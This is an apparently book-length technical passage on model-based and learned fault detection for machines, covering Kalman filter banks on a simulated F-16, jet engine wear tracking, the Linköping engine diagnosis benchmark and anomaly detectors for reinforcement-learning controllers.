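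Suppose the motor's bank has three hypotheses: the motor is healthy (initial probability 90%), the actuator is dead (5%), or the speed sensor reads 0.2 too low (5%). The command is 1, all three filters estimate the speed as 1, and the actuator then dies. The next two readings are 0.92 and 0.80. The innovation standard deviation is 0.067 in all three filters, so the factor in front of the exponential cancels.

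| Hypothesis | Start | First innovation | Probability after it | Second innovation | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 90% | −0.08 | 88% | −0.168 | 26% |
| Actuator dead | 5% | 0.02 | 10% | −0.018 | 63% |
| Sensor reads 0.2 too low | 5% | 0.12 | 2% | −0.048 | 11% |

The first reading is weak evidence of a fault, because noise in a healthy motor could easily produce an innovation of −0.08. The second reading is 2.5 standard deviations from the healthy filter's prediction but close to the dead-actuator filter's prediction, so a dead actuator becomes the most probable hypothesis.

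### Keeping unlikely hypotheses alive

If the motor runs without a fault for a long time, the formula makes the other hypotheses extremely improbable. The dead-actuator filter then has an average innovation of 0.2, or three standard deviations, and each reading divides the odds of that hypothesis by about 85 on average. At 20 readings a second, an ordinary computer rounds its probability to zero after about eight seconds. The formula multiplies the old probability to get the new one, so the probability stays at zero even if the actuator later fails.

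Designers therefore set a floor on each hypothesis's probability. With a floor of 0.001, the probability of the dead-actuator hypothesis rises above 90% after an average of only about four readings following the failure. The floor speeds up detection by overstating how often actuators fail, so the resulting numbers are not literal probabilities.

The interacting multiple-model filter, which Henk Blom and Yaakov Bar-Shalom developed in the 1980s, includes switching in the model itself. The designer specifies the probability π_ij that a machine in condition i changes to condition j in one step. Before each reading, the filter computes

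p_j⁻ = Σ_i π_ij p_i

so a hypothesis stays possible as long as the machine can switch to it. The filter also mixes the state estimates. Each Kalman filter starts its next step from an average of all the estimates, weighted by how likely the machine was to arrive from each condition.

Mixing helps because a filter whose hypothesis has been false has a poor estimate when that hypothesis becomes true. Without mixing, the dead-actuator filter predicts a speed of 0.8 while the motor is healthy and running at 1. When the actuator fails, the speed first drops to 0.9, but the healthy filter still predicts 1 and the dead-actuator filter still predicts 0.8. Both are wrong by the same amount, so on average the first reading doesn't distinguish between them. With mixing, the dead-actuator filter starts from a speed near 1, correctly predicts 0.9 and gains probability immediately.

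### Thirteen filters on a simulated F-16

Menke and Maybeck's *Sensor/Actuator Failure Detection in the Vista F-16 by Multiple Model Adaptive Estimation* (1995) tested a bank of this kind on a simulation of the VISTA F-16, a research version of the fighter. The bank had 13 filters: one for the healthy aircraft, five for dead actuators and seven for dead sensors. The simulated aircraft flew at Mach 0.4 and 20,000 feet, with a detailed flight control system but linearized aerodynamics.

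The bank identified a dead actuator on the left stabilator, one of the two horizontal tail surfaces, in about 0.2 seconds and a dead angle-of-attack sensor within 0.1 seconds. Menke and Maybeck report only one misidentification of a complete single failure in more than 2,000 runs, in a case they set up deliberately. When the pilot commanded a dead rudder, the aircraft barely turned, and the bank misidentified the failure as a dead yaw rate sensor. Both failures give a yaw rate reading near zero, so the bank could distinguish them only after other control surfaces turned the aircraft.

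Menke and Maybeck also left out the factor 1/√(2π S_j), which is larger for filters that assume a dead sensor because they predict less variation in the readings. When the innovations fit all the filters about equally well, the larger factor repeatedly raises the computed probability of a sensor failure and causes false alarms. Omitting the factor made the results more reliable, though no longer exactly Bayesian.

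### When no hypothesis is true

Bayes' rule compares the models only with one another. If all of them are wrong, their probabilities still add up to one and tend to concentrate on the model whose predictions are closest to the readings.

Suppose that extra friction lowers the motor's coefficient from 0.9 to 0.8, a value that none of the three filters assumes. The speed settles at 0.5. The average innovation is then −0.1 in the healthy filter, 0.1 in the dead-actuator filter and −0.06 in the filter that assumes a low sensor reading. Without a floor on the probabilities, the probability of the sensor fault would exceed 99% within a few seconds, although the sensor is working correctly. A controller that used this filter would act on a predicted speed of 0.76, about 50% above the true speed.

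An absolute test solves this by checking whether the leading filter's innovations are plausible on their own. Over 25 readings, the average innovation of −0.06 is more than four standard deviations from zero, so a test on the mean would normally reject the sensor hypothesis despite its probability of 99%. The diagnosis should then be "none of the listed conditions". If a controller's proof assumes the healthy model, engineers should test the healthy filter the same way, whatever its probability.

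Menke and Maybeck ran a similar check as an additional vote. After the stabilator failure, the velocity innovation of the filter that assumed no failure left its limits of two standard deviations. In the filter that assumed a stabilator failure, the innovation settled within its limits after about 0.3 seconds.

The check becomes harder when every model is slightly wrong, as on any real machine. Eide and Maybeck (1996), in *An MMAE Failure Detection System for the F-16*, moved the bank to a full nonlinear simulation, where the original design gave too many false and missed alarms. They raised the filters' assumed noise levels, which made the filters more tolerant of model error. In ten runs for each condition, the retuned bank identified all 12 single failures without false alarms.

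But raising the assumed noise, which made the relative probabilities reliable, also hid differences between the hypotheses and weakened the absolute test. Even when the aircraft was healthy, the healthy filter's innovations were generally neither white nor Gaussian. After a pitch rate sensor failed, the healthy filter and the correct filter had nearly identical innovations for every other sensor. Eide and Maybeck could still check sensor failures by looking for an offset or an oscillation, but a test on the size of the innovations no longer worked, and actuator failures left no equally clear sign.

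The bank also worked only near the flight condition it was designed for, in a region about 0.03 Mach wide and 3,000 feet high. Outside that region, model errors caused false alarms. Eide and Maybeck concluded that a few separate designs could not cover all flight conditions and that the filters would need continual adjustment.

### Partial and simultaneous faults

With a partial fault, too, all the listed hypotheses may be false. If the motor's actuator loses 40% of its effect, the average innovation is −0.08 in the healthy filter and 0.12 in the dead-actuator filter, so the evidence favors "healthy". A CUSUM on the healthy filter's innovations, with the limit of 16.2 used earlier, would detect the same fault in about 1.2 seconds.

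The F-16 results were similar. In level flight, the bank usually missed actuator losses below 50% and treated losses above 75% as complete failures. For losses in between, it split the probability between the healthy and dead-actuator hypotheses. The bank was also poor at detecting sensors that became noisier without failing completely, sometimes taking more than three seconds.

Adding filters for intermediate losses helps, but the bank grows quickly. With 12 possible failures there are 66 pairs, so covering all single and double failures takes 79 filters, including one for the healthy system. If each failure has four possible sizes, the number rises to 1,105.

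Menke and Maybeck avoided this by changing the bank as failures occurred. Once the probability of one failure had stayed above 90% for ten samples, the computer loaded a new set of 13 filters. One modeled that failure alone, 11 each modeled it together with one of the other failures, and one modeled a healthy aircraft in case the first diagnosis was wrong. This worked well when the first failure was in a sensor, but less well when it was in an actuator. When a flaperon (a control surface on the wing) and a stabilator failed 0.1 seconds apart, the bank identified only the stabilator failure. It identified both failures in the three other pairs tested at that spacing.

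### Choosing an input that separates the hypotheses

Some faults cannot be detected at a constant command, however long the detector runs. Suppose the motor's coefficient can be anywhere from 0.88 to 0.92, the disturbance stays within 0.01 and the sensor noise within 0.02. At a command of 1, a steady speed of 0.75 is possible both for a healthy motor with a coefficient of 0.88 and a disturbance of −0.01, and for a motor that has lost half its actuator effect, with a coefficient of 0.92 and a disturbance of 0.01.

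In active diagnosis, engineers choose an input for which the hypotheses predict different outputs. Here they can stop the motor, then apply a command of 1 for two steps. The uncertain coefficient multiplies the speed, so it has little effect while the motor is slow. The second reading must lie between 0.149 and 0.231 if the motor is healthy, and between 0.055 and 0.135 if the actuator has lost half its effect. These ranges do not overlap, so the reading rules out at least one of the two hypotheses.

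The ZETA software library by Rego and colleagues includes a method for designing such tests for linear plants. The engineer supplies a model for each hypothesis, and the program searches for an input sequence that keeps the models' sets of possible outputs, represented as zonotopes, from overlapping. The input can separate each pair of sets in several directions, and choosing among them requires integer variables, which makes the problem harder to solve as the number of models grows.

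Sheikhi and colleagues call active diagnosis promising but underexplored. They consider it most useful when noise is strong or when a fault resembles an ordinary disturbance, but warn that finding the best test input often leads to intractable optimization problems.

The test also disturbs the machine, because stopping the motor interrupts its work and a balancing pendulum cannot stop without falling. Menke and Maybeck instead added small oscillations, called dither, to the pitch, roll and yaw commands, because level flight alone gave the filters too little to compare. Continuous sine waves worked better than occasional pulses, which revealed a failure only when the next pulse arrived. The same dither moved the aircraft less after an actuator failed. Strengthening or reshaping the dither made four difficult double failures easier to identify. But pilots may object to strong dither, so Menke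 and Maybeck suggested letting them switch it off.

For a certified controller, the test must also be safe under every hypothesis. The proof assumes the equations being tested, so it cannot guarantee that the machine will stay in its certified region during the test. Engineers therefore have to check that the input is safe under the faulty models as well, but these may not include the true one. The test can at least reveal when the true model is missing. If the restarted motor's second reading is 0.3, it lies outside both predicted ranges, so neither model is correct.

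## Slow drift and small faults

Stopping and restarting the motor can reveal an actuator that has lost half its effectiveness. The smaller the loss, the less the motor differs from a healthy one, until the difference can't be distinguished from noise.

### One residual, two explanations

As the section on observers showed, an actuator loss of one sixth (16.7%) gives the same steady residual as a true coefficient of 0.88. At a command of 1, the speed settles where

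x = 0.9 x + 0.0833 (weak actuator)

x = 0.88 x + 0.1 (wrong coefficient)

Both equations give x = 0.833, and with a gain of 0.4 the observer's error settles at −0.033.

Changing to another constant command does not help distinguish a weak actuator from a wrong coefficient. The weak actuator adds −0.0167 u(k) to the error at each step, and the wrong coefficient adds −0.02 x(k). Once the speed has settled at 0.833 u, these two terms are equal for every u. Beard's analysis showed that they differ only while the speed is changing. The table shows the observer's error, without noise, after an engineer switches the motor off.

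| Steps after switching off | Weak actuator | Wrong coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.033 | −0.033 |
| 1 | −0.017 | −0.033 |
| 3 | −0.004 | −0.029 |
| 5 | −0.001 | −0.023 |
| 10 | 0.000 | −0.012 |

The largest difference is 0.024, about a third of the innovations' standard deviation. Even a test that uses the whole transient separates the two cases by only about one standard deviation, so a single stop is weak evidence. A start provides as much evidence as a stop. The engineer needs about 12 starts or stops at u = 1 to tell the cases apart with a 5% chance of error either way. At u = 3 the difference is three times as large, so two are enough.

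### How long a small shift takes to detect

Small changes also take longer to detect. An actuator loss of 3.4% shifts the motor's innovations by 0.1 standard deviations. For an average of one false alarm per million samples, Lorden's formula gives a detection delay of ln(1,000,000) / 0.005, or roughly 2,800 samples. The formula overstates the delay for such small shifts. Siegmund's approximation gives about 1,500 samples, or 75 seconds, for a CUSUM designed for this shift.

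A true coefficient of 0.8965 instead of 0.9 causes the same shift, so this speed depends on an almost perfect model.

The same CUSUM can also detect a fault that grows slowly. If the actuator loses one percentage point of its effect per hour, the CUSUM will normally raise an alarm within two hours, before the loss reaches 2%. A slow fault can go undetected for much longer if the controller compensates for it or the model adapts to it.

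### What feedback hides

Now suppose the command is no longer fixed, and a feedback controller adjusts it to keep the measured speed at 1. When the actuator loses one sixth of its effect, the controller raises the command to 1.2 and the speed returns to 1. An alarm on the speed alone would not go off until the controller reached its maximum command and the motor slowed down.

The fault still shows in the residual, because the observer receives the command as an input. At u = 1.2 the model predicts a faster motor, and the observer's error settles at −0.04, slightly larger than before. But a coefficient of 0.88 also leads to a command of 1.2 and an error of −0.04. A speed sensor that reads 0.2 too low produces the same two values, although the motor then actually turns at 1.2. The controller also removes the transients that could distinguish these cases, because it holds the measured speed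 steady.

### When the model adapts to the fault

Engineers often let a detector adapt so that small model errors do not cause false alarms. Suppose the motor's detector subtracts a running average of the residual with a time constant of one hour, and the actuator loses one percentage point of its effect per day at a constant command. The fault shifts the residual by 0.03 standard deviations a day, but the running average lags by only about an hour, so subtracting it removes nearly all of the shift. The remaining shift is about 0.001 standard deviations, even on day 50, when half the actuator's effect is gone. Without the running average, the shift would exceed 0.1 standard deviations within four days.

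Updating the model's coefficient can also hide the fault. At constant command, the data determine only the ratio of settled speed to command, so the software can fit an actuator loss of one sixth by changing the coefficient from 0.9 to 0.88. The residual returns to zero, but the coefficient, which was correct before, is now wrong. If the controller was certified at 0.9, engineers should keep a second residual that always uses the original model, because the residual from the updated model shows only whether the motor has changed since the last update.

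### Jet engines that wear

Jet engine monitoring has to adapt because every engine wears with use, and sand, salt and heat speed up the wear. Engineers do not count wear as a fault, but it shifts the measured speeds, temperatures and pressures much as a fault would.

Kobayashi and Simon (2006), in *Hybrid Kalman Filter*, designed a detector for NASA whose healthy baseline changes as the engine ages. It runs a nonlinear engine model with ten wear parameters, the efficiency and flow capacity of each of five components. A Kalman filter corrects the model's predictions using seven sensors. The detector computes one sum of squared residuals for the uncorrected model and another for the filter, and raises an alarm if either stays above its threshold for half a second. Engineers can update the baseline by putting new wear estimates into the engine model, without redesigning the filter.

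*Integration of On-Line and Off-Line Diagnostic Algorithms for Aircraft Engine Health Management* (Kobayashi and Simon, 2007) simulated an engine's life as 300 samples, each a few flights or days apart. Without updates, the uncorrected model's sum crossed its threshold at around sample 30, and from then on the detector would have flagged ordinary wear as a fault. The filter's sum crossed its threshold at around sample 130. With updates, both sums stayed fairly constant throughout the engine's life. Higher thresholds would also have prevented the false alarms, but the detector would then have missed more faults in newer engines.

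Updating does not remove every false alarm. In the 2006 study, Kobayashi and Simon simulated 300 flights with wear estimates up to 0.5 percentage points off. The detector raised no false alarms, as expected, because they had used the same 300 cases to set the thresholds. When they added unmodeled changes in the gap around the turbine blades, the detector raised false alarms in two to five of every 300 flights.

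The updated model can also be wrong without producing large residuals. Seven sensors cannot determine ten wear parameters uniquely, and the 2007 estimates for the fan and the low-pressure turbine drifted away from the true values. The residuals stayed small because the algorithm fits the parameters to the sensor readings. A controller whose proof depends on the parameters would need stronger evidence than small residuals.

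### Keeping faults out of the baseline

The same freedom allows an update to absorb a fault. Kobayashi and Simon check how well the fitted model matches the readings before each update, and investigate when the match is poor. A fault that resembles wear would pass this check. Their detector found sensor offsets of about 1.3 to 4.5 standard deviations at three stages of wear. However, the wear estimates came from an engine without faults, so the test does not show what happens if a fault is already present during an update.

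Engineers usually attribute gradual changes to wear and treat abrupt ones as possible faults, as Simon and Armstrong (2012) describe in *An Integrated Approach for Aircraft Engine Performance Estimation and Fault Diagnostics*. An incipient fault develops slowly, so it is likely to be recorded as wear. Maintenance staff may still notice from the record that one component is deteriorating unusually fast.

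Estimators designed for gradual wear have trouble with sudden changes. *Comparison of Adaptive Filters for Gas Turbine Performance Monitoring* (Borguet and Léonard) reports that Kalman filters track gradual deterioration accurately but either detect a rapid fault late or attribute it to several components. A later NASA design therefore uses two models. One adapts continuously, while the other serves as the baseline and receives new parameters only periodically. In simulations reported in *Implementation of an Integrated On-Board Aircraft Engine Diagnostic Architecture* (Armstrong and Simon, 2012), this design isolated the correct fault in about 70% of cases.

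Rinehart and Simon (2015) explain in *An Integrated Architecture for Aircraft Engine Performance Monitoring and Fault Diagnostics* that updating the baseline only periodically keeps an abrupt fault visible until the next update. A fault that grows over many updates can still become part of the baseline. They tested the design on data from a real engine on a C-17 transport aircraft. It raised no false alarms in the healthy runs, but they had chosen the thresholds by hand to avoid false alarms on fault-free data from the tests. The engine hardly wore during the tests, so they could not evaluate the wear tracking.

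Periodic updates are too slow if volcanic ash or a foreign object damages an engine within a single flight. Liu, Xue and Yuan (2017), in *Aircraft engine sensor fault diagnostics using an on-line OBEM update method*, update the baseline in flight once the estimated wear has changed by at least 2.5%. To keep a faulty sensor from corrupting the update, they use a generalized bank of filters and take the wear estimate from the filter that leaves out that sensor. They assume that no engine component is faulty, so their method would treat a damaged compressor as a worn one.

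### Measuring detectability by divergence

Engineers can estimate how detectable a fault is before choosing a detector, by comparing the distributions of the healthy and faulty residuals. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which determines the delay in Lorden's formula, is a common measure. If a fault shifts a Gaussian residual by m standard deviations and multiplies its variance by v, the divergence of the faulty distribution from the healthy one is

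D = ½ (m² + v − 1 − ln v)

A shift of 0.1 with unchanged variance gives a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.005. A 20% increase in variance with no shift gives 0.009, so it is easier to detect if the detector tests for changes in variance. *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2026) uses the divergence to design detectors for attackers who add a small constant error to a signal. Such an attack looks like a small sensor offset to the detector. The divergence suits this purpose because it does not depend on a particular test, and a CUSUM may detect an attack that a chi-square test misses.

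*Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) uses the divergence between a healthy reference and a Gaussian distribution fitted to a sliding window of Kalman filter innovations as an alarm statistic, to find attacks that keep every residual within its normal limits. This still requires a lot of data. For one residual and a window of 1,000 independent samples, a shift of 0.1 raises the average divergence from 0.001 to about 0.006. But a false-alarm probability of 0.001 requires a threshold of about 0.007, so the detector would miss the shift in most windows.

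Divergence can also measure how well engineers can distinguish two faults. At constant command, the weak actuator and the wrong coefficient have essentially the same distribution of residuals, so the divergence between them is close to zero even though both are detectable. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) defines detectability and isolation as divergences for a given control input, so both depend explicitly on the command. Its isolation measure adds up the divergences between one fault and all the others. The sum can be large even if two faults are indistinguishable, so engineers should also check the smallest of these divergences.

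The state distributions at a single moment may also overlap even when those of the whole trajectory do not. *Data-Driven Probabilistic Fault Detection and Identification via Density Flow Matching* (2026) therefore defines detectability by the Wasserstein distance between the joint distributions of the states at several times. In the motor, the states before and after a stop would together distinguish the two faults better than any single state.

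Faults can also be harder to detect in a machine that recovers quickly from disturbances. *Perron-Frobenius Contractive Operator Matching for Data-Driven Reachable Fault Identification and Recovery* (2026) bounds the gap between the healthy and faulty state distributions using the size of the fault's effect and the rate at which the system's trajectories converge. In the motor, an actuator loss of d changes the speed by 0.1 d per step, and a tenth of the accumulated change disappears at each step, so the total never exceeds d. If half disappeared at each step, the total would never exceed 0.2 d, and the same loss would be harder to see in the speed.

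### Longer windows, limits and planned changes

A longer window makes smaller faults detectable. The average of the motor's innovations reaches three standard deviations after 900 samples for a shift of 0.1, and after 3,600 for a shift of 0.05. A longer window does not help when the fault is smaller than the model error, because that error does not average out.

More data also cannot help if a fault's effects on the sensor readings cancel. In the 2006 engine simulations, the detector found 98 of 100 faults in the high-pressure turbine at the lowest damage level, but it failed to detect fan faults at any level. The fan's loss of efficiency and its loss of flow capacity pushed the readings in opposite directions. Kobayashi and Simon concluded that detecting fan faults would require different sensors.

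Engineers who track parameters can limit how the estimates change. Kobayashi and Simon allow each wear parameter to move only in the direction expected from wear. If a new estimate moves the other way, the algorithm keeps the old value. They added this rule because some estimates had moved in the opposite direction from the true values.

If the proof for a motor's controller covers coefficients from 0.88 to 0.92, engineers can raise an alarm when the estimate leaves that range. But when the command is constant, the actuator can lose up to one sixth of its effect while the estimate stays in the range, and the proof may not cover that loss. The software therefore has to estimate the coefficient and the actuator's strength separately, from data in which the command changes.

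Some of these data may come from normal operation. A bleed valve (which releases air from the compressor) was stuck open on a C-17 engine, but Rinehart and Simon could detect this only at higher power, because the valve is normally open at low power. Kobayashi and Simon similarly suggest combining data from several operating conditions, since the same wear affects the sensor readings differently in each.

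If normal operation varies too little, engineers can schedule test inputs and combine the results. A motor that stops and restarts once a day at u = 1 would give the 12 changes of command in six days, as long as the fault grows little in that time and no update absorbs it.

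## Residuals computed with learned models

The jet engine detectors adjust a few wear parameters in a physical model that engineers have already built. Building such a model takes a long time, and many machines lack one that is accurate enough for diagnosis. Engineers can instead record measurements from a healthy machine and train a neural network to predict them. The residual is still the measurement minus the prediction, so the same thresholds and sequential tests apply.

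For the motor, the network would take the latest speed reading and command and predict the next reading. Training minimizes the network's squared error on the recorded data, so the result depends on what the motor did during the recording. If engineers record only settled speeds at several commands, with the noise levels used earlier, the best linear prediction is about 0.63 y(k) + 0.37 u(k), whereas the true coefficients are 0.9 and 0.1. This model predicts settled speeds well, but when someone starts the healthy motor at u = 1, it predicts a speed of 0.37 after one step, while the motor reaches only 0.1. The residual of −0.27 is larger in magnitude than the −0.19 that a motor settles at after losing half its actuator's effect. Including starts and stops in the recording would bring the learned coefficients closer to the true ones.

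A learned residual also cannot show that the motor differs from the equations in a proof. If the true coefficient was 0.88 throughout a varied recording, a network trained on that recording learns roughly that value, and the residual averages zero even if the controller's proof assumed 0.9. To find the error, engineers would have to compare the recorded data with the proof's equations.

### Reconstruction and prediction

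An autoencoder is a network that compresses a set of readings into fewer numbers and reconstructs the readings from those numbers. After training on healthy data, it should reconstruct healthy readings well and others badly. In the motor's settled data, speed equals command, so one number is enough to reconstruct both. If the actuator loses one sixth of its effect, a command of 1 produces a speed of 0.83. An autoencoder that returns the nearest healthy pair reconstructs both as 0.92. The two errors are the same size, so they show that there is a fault but not where it is.

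To isolate faults, engineers can train several networks that each predict one signal from a few others. They can choose these signals from the minimally overdetermined sets of a structural model, a kind of model that needs no coefficients. A network that does not receive a sensor's reading cannot respond directly to an error in that sensor.

The choice of inputs matters because healthy data often contain several signals that carry the same information. In a healthy motor, the actuator sensor always matches the command. A network that receives both may rely on either one or on a mixture and predict equally well. If it weights them equally, a weak actuator produces half the residual that it would if the network used only the command. If the network uses only the actuator sensor, a weak actuator produces no residual. Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Machine Learning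 for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems*, warn that networks learn such correlations instead of causes, which can lead to false alarms and missed faults.

### The Linköping engine benchmark

Researchers at Linköping University in Sweden built a public benchmark for these methods using a four-cylinder Volvo engine on a test bench. They recorded eight sensors and two actuator commands 20 times a second while the engine followed a standard half-hour driving cycle. *The LiU-ICE Benchmark* (Jung, Frisk and Krysander, 2024) supplies a model of the engine's air path with 94 equations but no parameter values. According to the paper's structural analysis, all four fault types in the data can be detected and isolated from one another.

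Three of the faults make a pressure or air-flow sensor misread by a constant percentage, from −20% to +15%. The fourth is a leak through a 4 or 6 mm opening in the intake manifold. The engine's computer uses the faulty readings, so a sensor fault also changes how the engine runs.

Competitors in 2024 received four hours of data from one healthy drive and seven drives with faults. The organizers then tested the entries on 17 other drives, about 8.5 hours of data, which included fault sizes absent from the training data. *A fault diagnosis benchmark of technical systems with incomplete data* (Jung, Frisk and colleagues, 2025) describes all six solutions and reports their average results. In the table, the false-alarm rate is the share of healthy samples with an alarm, and the missed-detection rate is the share of faulty samples without one. The last column shows how often a solution ranked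 the true fault first after detecting it.

| Solution | Method | False alarms | Missed detections | True fault ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 learned predictors, followed by classifiers | 7.8% | 12.7% | 50.1% |
| 2 | Four small regression models with adapting coefficients | 0.0% | 16.9% | 85.5% |
| 3 | Distributions of the raw signals over 2.5 seconds | 41.6% | 15.5% | 48.8% |
| 4 | Neuro-fuzzy predictors with a count of recent alarms | 0.1% | 2.8% | 68.0% |
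| 5 | Deep network that classifies the signals directly | 69.5% | 12.6% | 37.2% |
| 6 | Autoencoders with classifiers | 63.8% | 21.4% | 42.3% |

The false-alarm rates are based on only part of the 8.5 hours of driving. In 16 of the 17 drives, the fault begins after about two minutes, so only the first two minutes can produce false alarms. All six solutions did well on the one drive without a fault. Jung and colleagues think that differences in ambient pressure and temperature between drives probably caused the false alarms.

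Solution 2, from the University of Bergamo, had no false alarms and the best isolation. One of its models predicts the intercooler pressure from the throttle position and its square, and keeps re-estimating its coefficients from recent data. Because these updates can keep a fault from showing in the residual, the Bergamo team monitored the coefficients themselves. Each model's coefficients change under some faults and not others, which gives a signature table like the one for the motor. Solution 4 missed the fewest faults. On the training drives, it detected faults in 4 to 39 seconds.

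Several solutions had performed much better on the training drives. On samples held out from those drives, Solution 5 had false-alarm rates of 8% to 16% and correctly isolated 80% to 99.6% of the faulty samples, depending on the fault. This test was much easier than a new drive because each held-out sample closely resembles its neighbors, recorded a twentieth of a second earlier and later.

The solutions also had trouble with faults whose size or sign differed from those in their training data. Solution 6 had trained on an intercooler pressure sensor that read 10% too high. When the sensor read 15% too high, the solution detected the fault in every sample but never identified it. Solution 1 had trained only on negative errors in the manifold pressure sensor and isolated positive ones poorly. Equations would have predicted that the residual changes sign when the error does.

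Most teams made little use of the supplied equations. Anna Sztyber-Betley, who designed Solution 1, tried to derive fault signatures from them but found that several minimally overdetermined sets of equations contained the same signals and had different fault sensitivities. A physical residual responds to the faults in the equations used to compute it, but a network trained on the same signals doesn't use those equations, so its fault signature is ambiguous. The theoretical result that all four faults are isolable therefore did not apply to the learned residuals.

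### A new driving cycle

The organizers ran another competition in 2025. Pill, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The DX Competition 2025 and Its Benchmarks*, warned competitors that the secret test data might come from a different driving cycle, which turned out to be the case. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) won with *Data-Driven Fault Detection and Isolation Enhanced with System Structural Relationships*.

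They trained an autoencoder on two complete healthy drives to detect faults. The detector flags a sample if any signal's reconstruction error exceeds that signal's threshold. An alarm starts when at least 80% of the samples in the last seven seconds are flagged, and it stays on for the rest of the drive. For isolation, they trained four small networks that each predict one signal from others chosen through structural analysis. Thresholds on the four resulting residuals isolated faults with only moderate success, so they trained another network on labeled faults to convert the residuals into a probability for each fault.

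On the supplied data, the system detected faults in 87% of faulty samples with no false alarms, and it gave the true fault an average probability of 73.8%. The team had used the same faulty drives to tune the thresholds and train the classifier. They measured false alarms on the healthy first minutes of those drives, which followed the same cycle as the autoencoder's training data.

The secret data came from city driving. The detection rate rose to 100%, but the average false-alarm rate was 52.6%, and on healthy driving it was 91.3%. Since an alarm stays on once raised, it came on within about the first tenth of the healthy driving, on average. The persistence rule needs at least 5.6 seconds of flagged samples, so a detector that was silent when a fault began would normally miss the first few seconds. The 100% detection rate therefore suggests that false alarms were usually already on when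 faults began. The entry still won, with a score of 71.2 against 60.5 for second place.

Coursey and colleagues explain that an autoencoder detects faults because it reconstructs unfamiliar data badly, but healthy city driving was also unfamiliar to their autoencoder. The same problem occurs with the settled motor. One step after a healthy start, the command is 1 and the speed is 0.1, so the autoencoder reconstructs both as 0.55. Each value is off by 0.45, more than five times the error caused by losing one sixth of the actuator's effect.

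Isolation carried over better to city driving, where the average probability assigned to the true fault was 66.2%, compared with 77.6% for the same three fault types in the supplied data. The structural choice of inputs may have helped, but the isolation networks, unlike the autoencoder, also had labeled examples of every fault.

Retraining on city driving would remove many of these false alarms, but another kind of driving could cause new ones. Coursey and colleagues suggest using more physical knowledge in the detector and letting the autoencoder keep learning from data assumed to be healthy. Continued learning could make the autoencoder treat a slowly growing fault as normal, as updating a jet engine's baseline can.

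### Networks that estimate their own uncertainty

A detector could instead recognize unfamiliar conditions and withhold judgment. Mohammadi and colleagues train an ensemble, a group of networks that start from different random weights and learn from the same healthy data. Network m predicts both a mean μₘ and a noise variance σₘ². For M networks with an average prediction μ, the two kinds of uncertainty are

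noise = (1/M) Σ σₘ²

unfamiliarity = (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ)²

The networks' predictions tend to be similar where there was plenty of training data and to differ elsewhere. For example, three networks trained on data from the motor near u = 1 might all predict a speed of about 1 there, but predict speeds of 2.2, 2.8 and 3.4 at u = 3.

If the disagreement exceeds a limit, the detector reports that the machine is outside the familiar range and draws no conclusion. Otherwise it compares the residual with a threshold of 2.58 times the predicted standard deviation, which combines both uncertainties. This threshold should give false alarms in 1% of samples. The detector also draws no conclusion when the residual is below the threshold, as is usual in consistency-based diagnosis.

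The next table shows the results on the Linköping engine, with each part of the method switched on or off. A missed detection here means that "no fault" remains a possible diagnosis while a fault is present.

| Check for unfamiliar conditions | Threshold | False alarms | Missed detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Fixed | 2.5% | 34.6% |
| On | Fixed | 2.3% | 37.0% |
| Off | Adaptive | 0.5% | 35.9% |
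| On | Adaptive | 0.5% | 38.4% |

The adaptive threshold accounts for nearly all of the reduction in false alarms. But the check for unfamiliar conditions reduced how often individual residuals raised alarms for faults that should not affect them, from 0.73% to 0.41%. A single alarm of this kind can rule out the correct diagnosis.

The check also hides some faults, because a fault can push the readings outside the range covered by the training data. It can miss unfamiliar readings too. If a signal hardly affected the networks' predictions during training, those predictions may still agree when the signal takes a value absent from the training data.

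Engineers can also check the operating conditions directly. *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* (2026) uses speed and torque to decide which suspicious readings to count. The method raised alarms for 80.0% of 31,500 groups of readings with injected faults and for 6.8% of 2,520 healthy groups.

A certified controller's proof may cover speeds at which nobody has recorded data from the motor. The learned monitor gives no result on whether the equations hold at those speeds, but a residual computed from the certified equations still works there.

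### Faults absent from the training data

A classifier trained on four faults will normally assign any new fault to one of the four. Lundgren and Jung (2020), in *Data-Driven Fault Diagnosis Analysis and Open-Set Classification of Time-Series Data*, avoid this by modeling each known fault separately. They divide the residuals into short batches, fit a probability distribution to each batch, and measure its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the distributions of batches recorded under each known condition. If a new batch is far from every known condition, they diagnose an unknown fault. If it is close to several conditions, all of those remain candidates. Solution 2 uses this method.

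The 2025 winners' rule is much weaker. Their system reports an unknown fault only if none of the four known faults has a probability above 0.35. Since the four probabilities add up to one, the largest is always at least 0.25, so this happens only when no known fault is clearly the most likely. The system would mislabel a new fault that resembles a known one as that known fault. Neither competition's test data included a new type of fault, so the results do not show how well any of these rules would detect one.

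Locating an unknown fault is harder than recognizing that it is new. In *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals*, Jung (2019) builds physical knowledge into the structure of each network, so that its residual corresponds to certain parts of the machine. The pattern of alarms can then indicate where the fault is without training data from faults. This depends on each network learning the physical relation it was designed for, and correlations in healthy data can prevent that.

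### Monitors for controllers trained by reinforcement learning

Researchers have begun to test similar monitors on controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, compare eight detectors on a controller that lands a simulated spacecraft. They test nine kinds of anomalies, including corrupted observations and changed dynamics. When an anomaly changes the actions or dynamics, they rerun the simulation instead of editing recorded data, because the controller reacts to the change and visits different states.

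One of the detectors uses an ensemble of networks that predict the next state from the current state and action. Each network draws several random predictions, and the anomaly score is the squared error of the closest one. The alarm threshold is the highest score in a separate set of healthy data. Both choices reduce false alarms but make the detector less sensitive, since a small change in the dynamics may still produce a state close to one of the predictions.

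Several of the eight detectors accurately recognized corrupted observations and sudden switches between operating regimes. Delayed observations remained difficult to detect, as did changes in how actions affect the next state, which include a weak actuator and any other error in the modeled effect of a command.

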